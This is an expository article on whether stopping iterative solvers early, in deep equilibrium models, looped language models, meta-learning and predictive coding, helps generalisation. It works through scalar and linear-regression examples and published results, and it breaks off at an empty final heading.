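# Does stopping iterative inference before it converges help neural networks generalise?

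## What is iterative inference, and which parts of it can be left unfinished?

In iterative inference, a neural network repeats one step many times, refining an internal state until that state stops changing. An ordinary feedforward network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers once. An iterative network solves a small problem for each input, usually an equation or a minimisation, and uses the solution as its output or as the signal it learns from. Zucchet and Sacramento (2022), in *Beyond backpropagation*, trace the idea to recurrent networks of the late 1980s, whose designers assumed that the network's activity settles into a steady state and computed gradients from that state alone. Interest revived around 2019, and since 2025 the same scheme has appeared in language models and in small networks that solve puzzles.

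The solver can take many steps to converge, so practitioners usually stop it early, which is called truncation. Truncation may reduce accuracy on new data, improve it, or make no difference.

Training a network that uses iterative inference involves two nested problems. The inner problem is the equation or minimisation that the solver works on afresh for each input, batch or task, while the weights stay fixed. The outer problem is training, which adjusts the weights using whatever the solver returns. In *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning*, Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues (2023) write the ideal outer problem as finding the weights θ that minimise a loss ℓ(z\*(θ)), where z\* is the exact inner solution. In practice the solver stops after N steps, so training instead minimises ℓ(z_N(θ)), a different problem whose best weights depend on N.

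### A layer with one number in it

The simplest example has a single number z as its state and the update z ← a·z + θ, where a is a fixed slope and θ is the trainable weight. The fixed point, the value that the update leaves unchanged, is θ/(1 − a), which is 10 when a = 0.9 and θ = 1. Starting from zero, the state after n steps is (1 − aⁿ)·θ/(1 − a), and the residual, how far the next step would move it, is aⁿ·θ.

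| Steps | State z | Residual | Distance to the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.59 | 5.90 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 0.12 | 1.22 |

A solver can measure the residual, but in this example the true distance is ten times larger, a factor of 1/(1 − a). A solver that stops once the residual drops below 0.001 needs 66 steps here, but it would need 10 if a were 0.5.

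Convergence here depends on *a* lying between −1 and 1. Such a map is contractive, meaning that each step brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) illustrates the same behaviour for a full-size network. When the slope is below 1 in magnitude, plain repetition converges. Above 1, it may diverge or oscillate, although the fixed point still exists and a more sophisticated solver can find it.

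### Systems that contain an inner problem

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is the scalar example scaled up. In *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), Bai, Kolter and Koltun replaced a stack of layers with a single layer f and took as the output the state z\* that satisfies z\* = f(z\*; x) for the input x. This is equivalent to an infinitely deep network whose layers all share their weights. The simplest solver applies the layer repeatedly from a zero start, as *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) notes, but Bai, Kolter and Koltun used Broyden's method, a root-finding algorithm that converges faster. It stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. They computed the gradient by implicit differentiation at the solution, which avoids storing the solver's intermediate states and cut memory use by up to 88%. The step limit matters more as training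 goes on. In 2021 the same researchers reported that a DEQ late in training can need over three times as many steps to reach the same tolerance, and they warned that a hard stop may then leave the state far from the fixed point.

Looped or recursive networks also apply one block repeatedly, but many of them are not guaranteed to converge. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers, of which two read the text, four form the loop and two produce the prediction. At 32 loops it is 132 layers deep. Ouro, the family of models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), uses four loops, and its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match models of up to 12 billion. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive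 Model are much smaller, with 27 million parameters or fewer, and solve Sudoku grids and mazes by revising a draft answer. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, point out that the states of such models often oscillate, cycle or drift. For a looped network, "unfinished" may only mean "stopped after fewer steps than usual", because there may be no finished state to compare with.

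Meta-learning aims to produce a network that can learn a new task from a few examples. The inner problem is itself a training run, which adapts the weights to one task. The outer problem is to find shared starting weights from which this adaptation works well across many tasks. MAML, the best-known method, takes as little as one gradient step per task. Its successor, iMAML, defines the adapted weights as the exact minimum of the task's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, and then has to approximate that minimum.

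Predictive coding comes from neuroscience. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next, and the network's energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. In the training cycle described in *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024), the input is held fixed at one end of the network and the correct label at the other. The activities in between adjust to lower the energy until they settle, and each weight then changes according to the errors next to it. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025) describes the settling as descent within a fixed energy landscape and the weight update as a change to that landscape. When such a network classifies new inputs, it computes the same thing as a feedforward network in a single pass, so stopping the settling early affects only the training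 signal.

Energy-based models in the wider sense use a network to assign an energy to every possible state, with low values for states that fit the data. Some predict by moving to a nearby energy minimum, and equilibrium propagation, a training method by Scellier and Bengio, computes its gradient by comparing two states settled in this way. Others generate images or text through a chain of noisy downhill steps. Training them requires samples from that chain, and using a short chain truncates the inference.

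### Three places to stop early

Suppose the outer problem is to make the scalar layer output 10. If the solver always converges, training finds θ = 1. If the solver stops after N = 5 steps in training, the state is only 4.10·θ, so training finds θ = 2.44 instead. Both versions output exactly 10. Using fewer forward steps in training therefore changes the learned weights, which can fully compensate for the truncation.

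Using fewer forward steps at test time does not change the weights. Let M be the number of steps at test. The layer with θ = 1, stopped at M = 5, gives 4.10, which is far from the target. The layer with θ = 2.44 is correct at M = 5 but reaches 24.4 if its solver runs to convergence. Both errors come from the mismatch between M and N, which makes the effects of test-time cuts easy to misread. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) describes a recursive language model with eight block applications whose prediction loss falls steadily as more of the eight run, by 1.43 nats in all (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss). The paper calls this measurement confounded, so it does not prove that the later steps do a lot of reasoning. The scalar layer suggests one possible reason, which is that weights fitted to one depth can fail at another whatever the extra steps contribute. A common remedy is to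 draw N at random during training. Huginn was trained this way, with a mean of 32, and *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) explains that no depth is then unfamiliar to the model.

A shortened backward pass leaves the forward computation unchanged and ignores the earlier steps only when calculating the gradient. In the scalar layer, a small increase in θ raises the fixed point by 1/(1 − a) = 1 + a + a² + … = 10 times as much. Keeping only the first K terms of this series gives 1 for K = 1 and 4.10 for K = 5. The one-step gradient in HRM is the K = 1 case, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) explains that it assumes the state has already reached a fixed point. At K = 1, the scalar gradient has the right sign but is a tenth of the right size. Whether gradients with such errors can still train a large network depends on conditions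 that don't appear in the scalar case.

HRM combines these settings in one system. According to *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), each pass evaluates HRM's two small networks six times and sends gradients through only the last two evaluations, when the residual is probably still well above zero. In training, a learned halting rule moves on to the next Sudoku after an average of fewer than 2 passes out of a possible 16. All 16 passes run at test time, so HRM shortens the forward computation only in training.

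"Early stopping" usually means ending the outer problem early, which is different from anything described above. The person training the network watches the error on held-out data and stops updating the weights once that error stops falling. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that this can help because networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and mislabelled ones later. The benefit mostly disappears when the labels are clean and the classes are separable.

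This explanation does not carry over directly to a DEQ's inner solver. The equation it solves contains the input but no label, so stopping early cannot directly leave label noise unfitted. In meta-learning, the inner problem does contain labels, and taking a few gradient steps on a new task is early stopping within that task. Predictive coding is closer to meta-learning, since the label is present while the activities settle. For linear problems, filter factors describe exactly which parts of a solution an early stop suppresses.

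### What would count as an improvement

Training error is the average loss on the examples the network learned from, and test error is the average loss on examples kept aside. Test error estimates the generalisation error, which lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh define as the expected loss on future cases from the data distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on training data and on test data, and a large gap means overfitting. Ramzi and colleagues mention a DEQ that reaches 90% accuracy on the training images of ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, and 80% on its test images, a gap of ten points.

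Regularisation is any change to the learning method that is meant to reduce error on new data rather than on the training data. It is often explicit, such as a penalty on large weights, but it can also be implicit, when the algorithm tends towards some solutions over others. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) describes such a bias among models that all fit the observed data perfectly. Such models are common because large networks are overparametrised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training set, so the data alone do not determine which solution training will find. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that these phenomena are not peculiar to neural networks and that simple linear models reproduce them, which gives some support for reasoning from small examples.

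The answer also depends on the test data. In an in-distribution test, the new examples come from the same source as the training data. A harder test might use larger mazes than any in training. Extra solver steps might help on these mazes and do nothing on ordinary ones, so a result from one kind of test can't be assumed to hold for the other.

Papers in this literature tend to conflate three claims about truncation. The first is that it saves time or memory. The second is that it leaves test error about the same as running the solver to completion would. The third is that it improves performance on new data compared with a finished solver. Only the third is the regularisation claim, and a lower test error is not enough to establish it, since truncation can also lower test error by making the weights easier to train or by freeing time for more training.

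Shen and Li (2026), in *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, separated the effect of shortening the backward pass from the effect of the extra training this allows. They trained a looped language model of 144 million parameters with gradients through either the last four or the last eight loops, and left the forward pass unchanged. On identical data, the four-loop version took 82% of the time and ended with a slightly higher test loss, 3.294 against 3.270 nats per token. When they used the saved time for 890 more updates with fresh text, the four-loop loss fell to 3.252, below that of the eight-loop model. This gain came from the longer training, so it is not evidence that truncation regularises. With four times the training budget, the eight-loop version did better in three of four repeated runs.

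## When does stopping a solver early reduce error on new data?

Linear regression is the best-understood case in which stopping a solver early can reduce error on new data. Gradient descent moves towards the coefficients that minimise squared error on the training set, and an exact formula gives the coefficients after each step. The formula shows why stopping early can help, and so what a solver inside a neural network would need to benefit in the same way.

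### What N steps keep

A regression on many inputs splits into independent one-dimensional problems, one for each eigenvector of the inputs' covariance matrix. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and gradient descent changes the coefficient w along each one without affecting the others. The curvature λ in each direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it. When λ is large, the training loss rises steeply as w moves away from its best-fitting value ŵ.

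The loss along one direction is ½λ(w − ŵ)², so its gradient is λ(w − ŵ). A step of size η changes w to w − ηλ(w − ŵ), which multiplies the remaining distance to ŵ by 1 − ηλ. This is the scalar layer from the previous section with a = 1 − ηλ. After N steps from zero,

w_N = (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᴺ) · ŵ.

The fraction in front of ŵ is the filter factor, the share of the converged solution that the solver has reached when it stops. With η = 0.5 and N = 10, the solver reaches 99.9% of the solution along a direction of curvature 1 and 4.9% along a direction of curvature 0.01.

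Ridge regression also shrinks coefficients, but through an explicit penalty. It adds ½αw² to the loss and solves the new problem exactly, which keeps a fraction λ/(λ + α) of ŵ. If α = 1/(ηN), ridge and early-stopped gradient descent nearly agree in shallow directions, where both keep a fraction of about ηNλ, but they differ in steep ones. In the example, α is 0.2, so ridge keeps 4.8% of ŵ in the shallow direction and 83% in the steep one, where gradient descent keeps almost all of it.

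The stopped solution also exactly solves a penalised problem, but the penalty is not ridge. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that the weights after N steps minimise the training loss plus a quadratic penalty whose strength in each direction is λ/((1 − ηλ)⁻ᴺ − 1). This strength is 0.001 in the steep direction above and 0.19 in the shallow one, whereas ridge would apply 0.2 to both. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a way to estimate the penalty that trained weights imply. On a regression stopped at step 500, solving the penalised problem with the estimated penalty reproduced the stopped weights.

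### Why the noise comes last

Training labels contain noise, so ŵ differs from the true coefficient, most of all in shallow directions. The inputs barely vary along these directions, so the labels carry little information about the coefficient and a small amount of noise can move the fit a long way. The variance of ŵ is v/λ, where v is the noise variance of one label divided by the number of training examples. A smaller λ also makes fitting slower, so gradient descent fits the least reliable coefficients last.

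If φ is the filter factor and w\* the true coefficient, the expected squared error in one direction is

(1 − φ)²·w\*² + φ²·v/λ.

The first term is the signal the solver has not yet fitted, and it falls with every step. The second is the noise it has fitted so far, which grows. The table shows their sum for two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, true coefficients 1 and 0.5, v = 0.01 and η = 0.5.

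| Steps | Share kept, curvature 1 | Share kept, curvature 0.01 | Error without noise | Expected error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.049 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 44 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Converged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.01 |

With noise, stopping after 10 steps gives an error of 0.24, against 1.01 at convergence. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shallow direction. Running to convergence recovers the coefficient in that direction but adds an error of 1.00, whereas leaving the coefficient at zero would add only its square, 0.25. The error is lowest at around 44 steps. Without noise, the error falls at every step, from 0.23 after 10 steps to zero at convergence, so stopping early never reduces it.

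These figures measure error in the coefficients, and they also give the prediction error on new inputs only if those inputs vary equally in both directions. If the new inputs resemble the training inputs, they hardly vary in the shallow direction, so coefficient error in that direction adds little to the prediction error. The expected prediction error is then 0.012 after 10 steps and 0.020 at convergence, a much smaller gain. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, draw the same distinction between recovering a signal and predicting new data, and point out that most older work on stopping rules concerns recovery.

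### Semiconvergence in image reconstruction

That older work comes from inverse problems, which involve reconstructing an object from indirect measurements. A CT scan, for example, reconstructs an image from X-ray projections. Many such problems are ill-posed, meaning that tiny measurement errors can produce huge errors in the exact solution. The standard iterative method, Landweber iteration, is gradient descent on the squared misfit to the measurements. Ali and colleagues trace early stopping for these problems to Strand in 1974, and for training neural networks to Morgan and Bourlard in 1989.

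Users of these methods saw the reconstruction improve for a while and then fill with noise, a pattern that Natterer named semiconvergence. In *Semi-convergence and relaxation parameters for a class of SIRT algorithms*, Elfving, Nikazad and Hansen (2010) explain it by splitting the error into an iteration error and a noise error, which correspond to the two terms above. They also show that in shallow directions, only the product of step size and step count matters.

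The best number of steps therefore depends on the solver. *A multi-level preconditioned Krylov method* (2013) compares three solvers on one noisy tomography problem. The error reached its minimum after 3,000 steps of a Landweber-type method, after 100 steps of a faster solver, and after 14 steps once that solver had a good preconditioner, a transformation of the problem that speeds up convergence. A faster solver also starts fitting the noise sooner. According to *Least-squares methods with Poissonian noise*, mathematicians have rigorously proved semiconvergence, the tendency to fit the noise last, for only a limited number of algorithms. This matters for equilibrium models that use accelerated solvers such as Broyden's method.

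Practitioners often choose the stopping point with the discrepancy principle, which *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) describes as a standard approach. They stop when the misfit to the measurements has fallen to about the size of the noise, since any closer fit would be fitting the noise. The rule requires an estimate of the noise level. A tolerance on a DEQ's residual looks similar, but it limits numerical error and is unrelated to noise in any data.

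Santos's *Equivalence of regularization and truncated iteration for general ill-posed problems* (1996) proved that directly regularised solutions of linear systems are equivalent to truncated runs of certain iterative methods. Fleming's *Equivalence of regularization and truncated iteration* (1990) had covered only matrices of full rank. The equivalence allows great freedom in choosing the iteration. Sonthalia and colleagues show, for instance, that a single gradient step can reproduce ridge regression exactly if each direction has its own specially chosen step size. An ordinary solver with one step size applies the penalty implied by its own filter, and that penalty may not be one anyone would have chosen.

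### How stopping compares with an explicit penalty

Ali and colleagues compared ridge with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, in which ηN becomes a continuous time t. They matched the two by setting the ridge penalty to 1/t. Gradient flow's expected error in the coefficients is then at most 1.69 times ridge's at every stopping time, for any true coefficients and any inputs. If both methods use their best settings and the true coefficients are random with no preferred direction, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the best stopped solution was 0.4% worse than the best ridge solution.

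These bounds limit how much worse than ridge early stopping can be, but *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can also be much better. For every linear regression that meets the paper's assumptions, suitably stopped gradient descent has an excess error at most a constant times ridge's. On some problems, even the best-tuned ridge has a larger excess error, by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. The worked example suggests that this happens because the penalty that suppresses noise in shallow directions also shrinks the signal in steep ones. The matched ridge penalty permanently removes 17% of the steep coefficient, while the stopped solver has 0.1% left to fit after 10 steps, and this remainder shrinks exponentially with further steps.

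Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran gradient descent on a loss that already contained a ridge penalty. When the penalty was at or above its optimal strength, the error on new data fell with every step, so stopping early did not help. Without the penalty, stopping at the best possible step still gave a higher error than optimal ridge, except in degenerate cases. The results differ because Stark and Steinberger, unlike Wu and colleagues, assume that the true coefficients have no preferred direction. This assumption makes ridge optimal, and Stark and Steinberger note that their results fail if the signal lies along the steepest direction.

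Sonthalia and colleagues proved the same limit for a wider range of step-size schedules. They also showed that, without a penalty, stopping at some finite time always gives lower error on new data, on average, than running to convergence, if the labels contain noise and the steps don't shrink too fast. To test this, they took 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and generated labels from a random linear rule plus noise. With no penalty on the MNIST images, stopping early helped under five of the six schedules. The exception was an exponentially shrinking step size, which makes the solver stall before it fits the noise and so has the same effect as stopping early. The benefit was smaller at half the optimal penalty and disappeared at one and a half times the optimal penalty.

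### From regression to neural networks

Part of the theory holds outside least squares. Wu and colleagues cite a result for all smooth convex problems, in which solutions along the gradient descent path differ from matched penalised solutions by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 in size and by at most 45 degrees in direction. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general method for such comparisons, though it describes its inequalities as somewhat coarse. The method also covers mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that measures distance differently. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the evidence for neural networks is mostly experimental.

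The closest neural counterpart to Landweber iteration is the deep image prior. This method trains a convolutional network, starting from random weights, to reproduce one noisy or incomplete image, with no other training data. The network first produces a clean version of the image and later adds the noise. *Self-Validation* (2021) reports that such a network fits a natural image much faster than pure noise. The paper attributes this to the bias of convolutions towards smooth, low-frequency structure, which dominates natural images. Smooth structure here corresponds to the steep directions of the regression.

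Stopping early does reduce error, but it is hard to know when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, criticised most earlier papers for reporting the best result along the run, which could be identified only by comparing with the clean image. Wang and colleagues proposed stopping when the output fluctuates least from step to step. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, found that this rule often stops too soon. On Urban100, a set of pictures of buildings, its results were on average 2.75 decibels worse than the best step of the same run, which corresponds to nearly twice the squared error.

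The paper's own stopping rule works like a validation set. If a second photograph of the same scene had independent noise, the squared distance from the network's output to that photograph would equal, on average, the squared distance to the clean image plus a constant, so both would be smallest at the same step. A second photograph rarely exists, so one version of the rule compares one colour channel of the output with a different channel of the noisy input. This reduced the loss on Urban100 to 0.18 decibels. The best step was 1,748 in one example and 2,761 in another with a different kind of noise, so no fixed N would have suited both.

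In *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia*, Buskulic, Fadili and Quéau prove a bound on when to stop for a simplified version: fully connected networks with smooth activations, whose initial weights meet certain conditions. They also mention earlier work in which convolutional networks recovered images from few measurements without early stopping.

### What an inner loop would need

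In all these cases the solver fits noisy data. The inner solver of an equilibrium or looped network usually doesn't, so whether the result applies to it depends on several properties of the inner problem.

Stopping early can reduce error only if the exact inner solution is wrong. It can be wrong because of noise or because of misspecification, meaning that the inner objective isn't the one that matters. For example, suppose the shallow direction has no noise, but its objective has its minimum at 1.5 when the right answer is 0.5. The squared error is then 0.18 after ten steps and 1.00 at convergence. In the noise-free column of the table, the exact solution is the right answer, so truncation can only add error.

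The starting point also has to be a reasonable guess, because a stopped solver keeps most of its starting value in shallow directions, where it moves slowly. Ali and colleagues show that stopped gradient flow is the best possible estimate under a prior belief shaped like a bell curve, centred on the starting point, narrow in shallow directions and wide in steep ones. In the example, zero is a good guess for a coefficient of 0.5. If the solver had started that coefficient at 3, the total error after 10 steps would be 5.67, more than five times the error at convergence. In meta-learning, the outer problem learns the starting point, which makes this requirement easier to meet.

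For stopping after a few steps to reduce error, most of the signal has to lie in the fast directions. If the shallow coefficient were 2 instead of 0.5, stopping after 10 steps would give an error of 3.63, against 1.01 at convergence. Some stopping point would still be better than convergence, as Sonthalia and colleagues' theorem implies, but it would be at about 320 steps, with an error of 0.81. The theorem is therefore of limited use to someone who truncates to save time, because the stopping point it guarantees when there is noise may come far later than the few steps a network can practically run.

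Finally, stopping early should help most when nothing else already regularises the solution. Stark and Steinberger's result suggests that it helps little when the inner problem has its own well-tuned penalty.

A DEQ's learned equation z = f(z; x) may meet none of these requirements. It contains no label, and training has adjusted the weights so that its exact solution leads to the right output, so the gap between z_N and z\* is purely iteration error. The hidden state starts at zero only by convention, and there is no reason to expect good answers to lie near zero. In regression, how fast the solver converges along a direction depends on how much information the data contain about it. In a DEQ, it depends on the slope of the learned layer, so the slow directions need not be the unreliable ones. They may even be the most useful. For example, a network that solves mazes might need many steps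 because information has to travel from one end of the maze to the other, and the last part of the answer to arrive would then be the part that iteration is needed for.

The weights contain errors because they come from a finite training set, and slow directions magnify those errors. Stopping early reduces this magnification, but it shrinks the signal by the same factor. In the scalar layer with a = 0.9, an error in θ becomes ten times larger at the fixed point but only 4.1 times larger after five steps. By the error formula, cutting an already trained layer to five steps lowers the expected error only if the typical error in θ is more than about 65% of θ. A weight that uncertain would be a poor basis for any prediction. If the layer is also trained with five steps, training can compensate by enlarging θ.

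Some equilibrium models do have noise in the inner equation. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Riccio, Ehrhardt and Benning, 2022) studies models that reconstruct images by alternating a Landweber step, which adjusts the image to fit the noisy measurements, with a learned network that cleans it up. The classical argument for stopping early could apply here. But the network is trained so that the fixed point matches the clean image, which makes it a learned regulariser tuned for a solver that runs to convergence. Stopping early could still help if that tuning is poor or the measurements are noisier than those in training. If the tuning is good, the linear theory predicts that error will keep falling until the solver converges.

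## Does a network trained with an unfinished solver improve when the solver is allowed to finish?

Ramzi and colleagues ran the solvers of several trained deep equilibrium models (DEQs) for extra steps at test time and found almost no improvement. They attribute this to training, which fits the weights to the state after N steps and never evaluates the loss at the exact fixed point. Many researchers had expected longer runs to help, because a DEQ is defined by its fixed point and not by the solver that finds it, so an unfinished solver should only approximate a finished one. Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), for example, wrote in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging* that "the computational budget can be selected at test time".

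### One weight fitted through N steps

The scalar layer from the first section, z ← 0.9·z + θ, shows the effect exactly. If training fits θ so that the state after N steps is 10, the state after M steps at test time is

z_M = 10 · (1 − 0.9ᴹ) / (1 − 0.9ᴺ),

which equals 10 only when M = N. The table compares a layer trained with N = 5 and a layer trained with N = 20.

| Test steps M | Residual, N = 5 | Output, N = 5 | Output, N = 20 |
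|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.78 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 15.9 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 21.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 24.1 | 11.2 |
| Converged | 0 | 24.4 | 11.4 |

In the layer trained with five steps, the residual keeps shrinking after step 5 while the error grows, because the exact solution of the layer's equation is the wrong output. A layer trained with N steps overshoots the target at convergence by a fraction 0.9ᴺ/(1 − 0.9ᴺ), which is 144% for N = 5, 14% for N = 20 and 0.5% for N = 50. Extra steps therefore add a large error when the solver was far from convergence after N steps, and almost none when it had nearly converged.

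### The general result

Ramzi and colleagues proved a version of this for states and weights with many dimensions. Their inner problem is affine, meaning linear plus a constant:

f(z, θ) = K_inᵀ(Bz + Uθ + c) = 0.

The matrix B determines how the state feeds back on itself, U how the weights enter, and K_in allows for problems with more than one solution. The solver repeats z ← z − η·f(z, θ) from a fixed starting point z₀. The outer loss is quadratic, ℓ(z) = ½‖K_out·z − ω‖², where K_out reads an output from the state and ω is the target. Setting K_in = K_out = η = 1, B = 0.1, U = −1, c = 0 and ω = 10 recovers the scalar layer.

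After N steps, the state depends linearly on the weights:

z_N(θ) = K_inᵀ·E_N·U·θ + r_N, with E_N = ((I − ηBK_inᵀ)ᴺ − I)(BK_inᵀ)⁻¹.

The vector r_N contains all the terms that do not depend on θ. E_N is the only factor multiplying θ that changes with the number of steps. In the scalar layer, E_N·U is (1 − 0.9ᴺ)/0.1.

Let θ_N be the weights that minimise the training loss after N steps. The paper studies

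D(N, ΔN) = ℓ(z_{N+ΔN}(θ_N)) − ℓ(z_N(θ_N)),

the change in training loss when the solver takes ΔN extra steps and the weights stay as they are. A negative D means that the extra steps helped. Theorem 1 limits how negative D can be. With C = K_out·K_inᵀ,

D(N, ΔN) ≥ −½‖(P(C) − P(C·E_N·U))(K_out·r_N − ω)‖²,

where P(X) is the projection onto the vectors that the matrix X can produce. P(C) covers every change in the output that the solver could make if nothing restricted it. P(C·E_N·U) covers the changes that adjusting θ can make after N steps. The proof splits the loss after N steps into the right-hand side (without its minus sign) and a remainder that no number of steps can alter. The bound is therefore the part of the loss that training left behind but some reachable state could still remove. It does not contain ΔN, so it holds for any number of extra steps.

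Put this way, the theorem is close to common sense, since a loss cannot fall below its minimum. Its first corollary covers overparametrised models, which here means that U is surjective, so for any vector there is a θ that makes Uθ equal to it. The two projections then coincide, the bound is zero, and D(N, ΔN) ≥ 0 for every ΔN. Training has already brought the loss after N steps as low as any reachable state could, so extra steps can only keep it there or raise it. Ramzi and colleagues call this inner iterations overfitting. The model overfits to the step count, which can happen without overfitting to the training examples.

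The second corollary covers models with fewer weights. If the entries of U are independent draws from a bell curve, K_in is invertible and the outer loss has a single minimum (strong convexity, to be exact), then on average

E[D(N, ΔN)] ≥ −½ · (1 − min(d_x, d_θ)/d_x) · (ρ(K_out)·‖r_max‖² + ‖ω‖²).

Here d_θ is the number of weights, d_x is the number of dimensions they would have to control, ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) and r_max is the largest of the vectors r_N. The factor in the middle is a quarter with 15 weights for 20 dimensions, and zero with 20 weights.

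A small example shows how a model with too few weights can benefit from extra solver steps at test time. Let two states share one weight θ. One has slope 0.9 and target 10, and the other has slope 0.5 and target 2. Both targets are exact fixed points when θ = 1, so training with a converged solver would reach zero loss. With N = 5, no value of θ fits both targets, so truncation leaves an error that training can't remove. The best compromise is θ = 2.18, with a loss of 3.05. One extra step lowers the loss to 2.67, but a second raises it to 3.70, and running to convergence raises it to 72.9. The best M is therefore 6, one step past N and far short of convergence.

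Weights can adapt to N even when they are trained with implicit differentiation, whose formula assumes a converged solver. Theorem 2 shows that, for overparametrised affine problems with a strongly convex loss, implicit differentiation and unrolling lead to the same weights if N is large enough for training to converge. In the scalar layer with N = 5, for example, unrolling gives the gradient 4.10·(z₅ − 10) and implicit differentiation gives 10·(z₅ − 10). Both are zero when z₅ = 10, so training stops there with either method.

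These results concern only the training loss. Ramzi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that training loss is a good proxy for test loss when there is enough data. The proxy is least reliable for overparametrised models, which can fit their training set and still do much worse on new examples. A regulariser is meant to narrow that gap, so the theorem cannot establish whether truncation acts as one. The theorem's assumptions also exclude nonlinear layers, the losses used for classification, and the accelerated solvers that most DEQs use.

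### What happens in trained equilibrium models

Ramzi and colleagues evaluated published DEQs, with their original weights, on test data from four tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling each pixel of street scenes (Cityscapes), predicting Wikipedia text (WikiText), and estimating motion between film frames (optical flow on Sintel). They changed only the number of solver steps at test time, and set the tolerance so low that the solver always used all of them.

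On all four tasks, performance improved as M approached N and then levelled off. Using fewer steps than in training was almost always worse. The residual kept falling after step N, so the plateau did not arise because the solver had converged. The results were least regular for optical flow, where a few extra steps made performance slightly worse, a very large number made it better, and there was no clear trend in between.

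The first corollary does not strictly apply to the ImageNet network, because its training accuracy is 90% and extra solver steps could in principle reduce the remaining training loss. The curves show no such reduction, so the measured benefit was smaller than the theory would have allowed.

Weights that have adapted to the solver are enough to explain why performance plateaus at N, even though further steps bring the solver closer to the exact solution. The scalar layer also does best at M = N, for every choice of N, and it contains no noise and no test set, so the plateau alone doesn't show that truncation regularises. A test of regularisation would train several networks with different N, run each with its own N, and compare both training and test error. The ImageNet experiment is only a partial check, but its result counts against regularisation. If stopping early had been limiting overfitting,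 adding the missing steps should have lowered the error on training images and raised it on test images. Instead, the training and test curves looked similar.

In super-resolution, the task of sharpening low-resolution photographs, an ordinary DEQ had a lower test loss with fewer steps than in training, while ELDER, a variant whose layer is the gradient of a learned energy, did better with more. Ramzi and colleagues suggest that training had not found the best weights or that the models were not overparametrised. The ordinary DEQ's result is weak evidence that truncation helps, because there was only one network of each kind and the effects went in opposite directions.

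All of these tests use new examples of the same difficulty as the training data. On harder test problems, a property called path independence helps to predict which networks can benefit from extra steps.

### Meta-learning gains from extra steps

In meta-learning, one set of shared weights has to serve many tasks with conflicting demands, as the single θ above had to serve two targets. Under the theory, extra steps could therefore help. Ramzi and colleagues tested MAML and iMAML on a standard toy problem, where a small network adapts to a new sine wave from 10 points in each task. Test error was lowest after far more inner steps than were used in training, but before the inner problem converged. They also cite a text-to-speech system that takes 100 inner steps per task in training and 10,000 at test time.

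Another iMAML experiment varied how hard the training tasks were to fit by using between one and 25 batches of them. The better a model fitted its training tasks, the less its training loss fell when it took extra steps. The second corollary predicts this, although good fit is only a stand-in for overparametrisation, which is hard to measure directly.

The minimum in test error before convergence has at least two possible causes. It could be a compromise between conflicting tasks, as in the two-state example. It could also be the usual benefit of early stopping, because the adapted network can overfit the handful of labelled points in the inner problem here. The curve of test error against steps looks the same in both cases.

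### Step counts in image reconstruction

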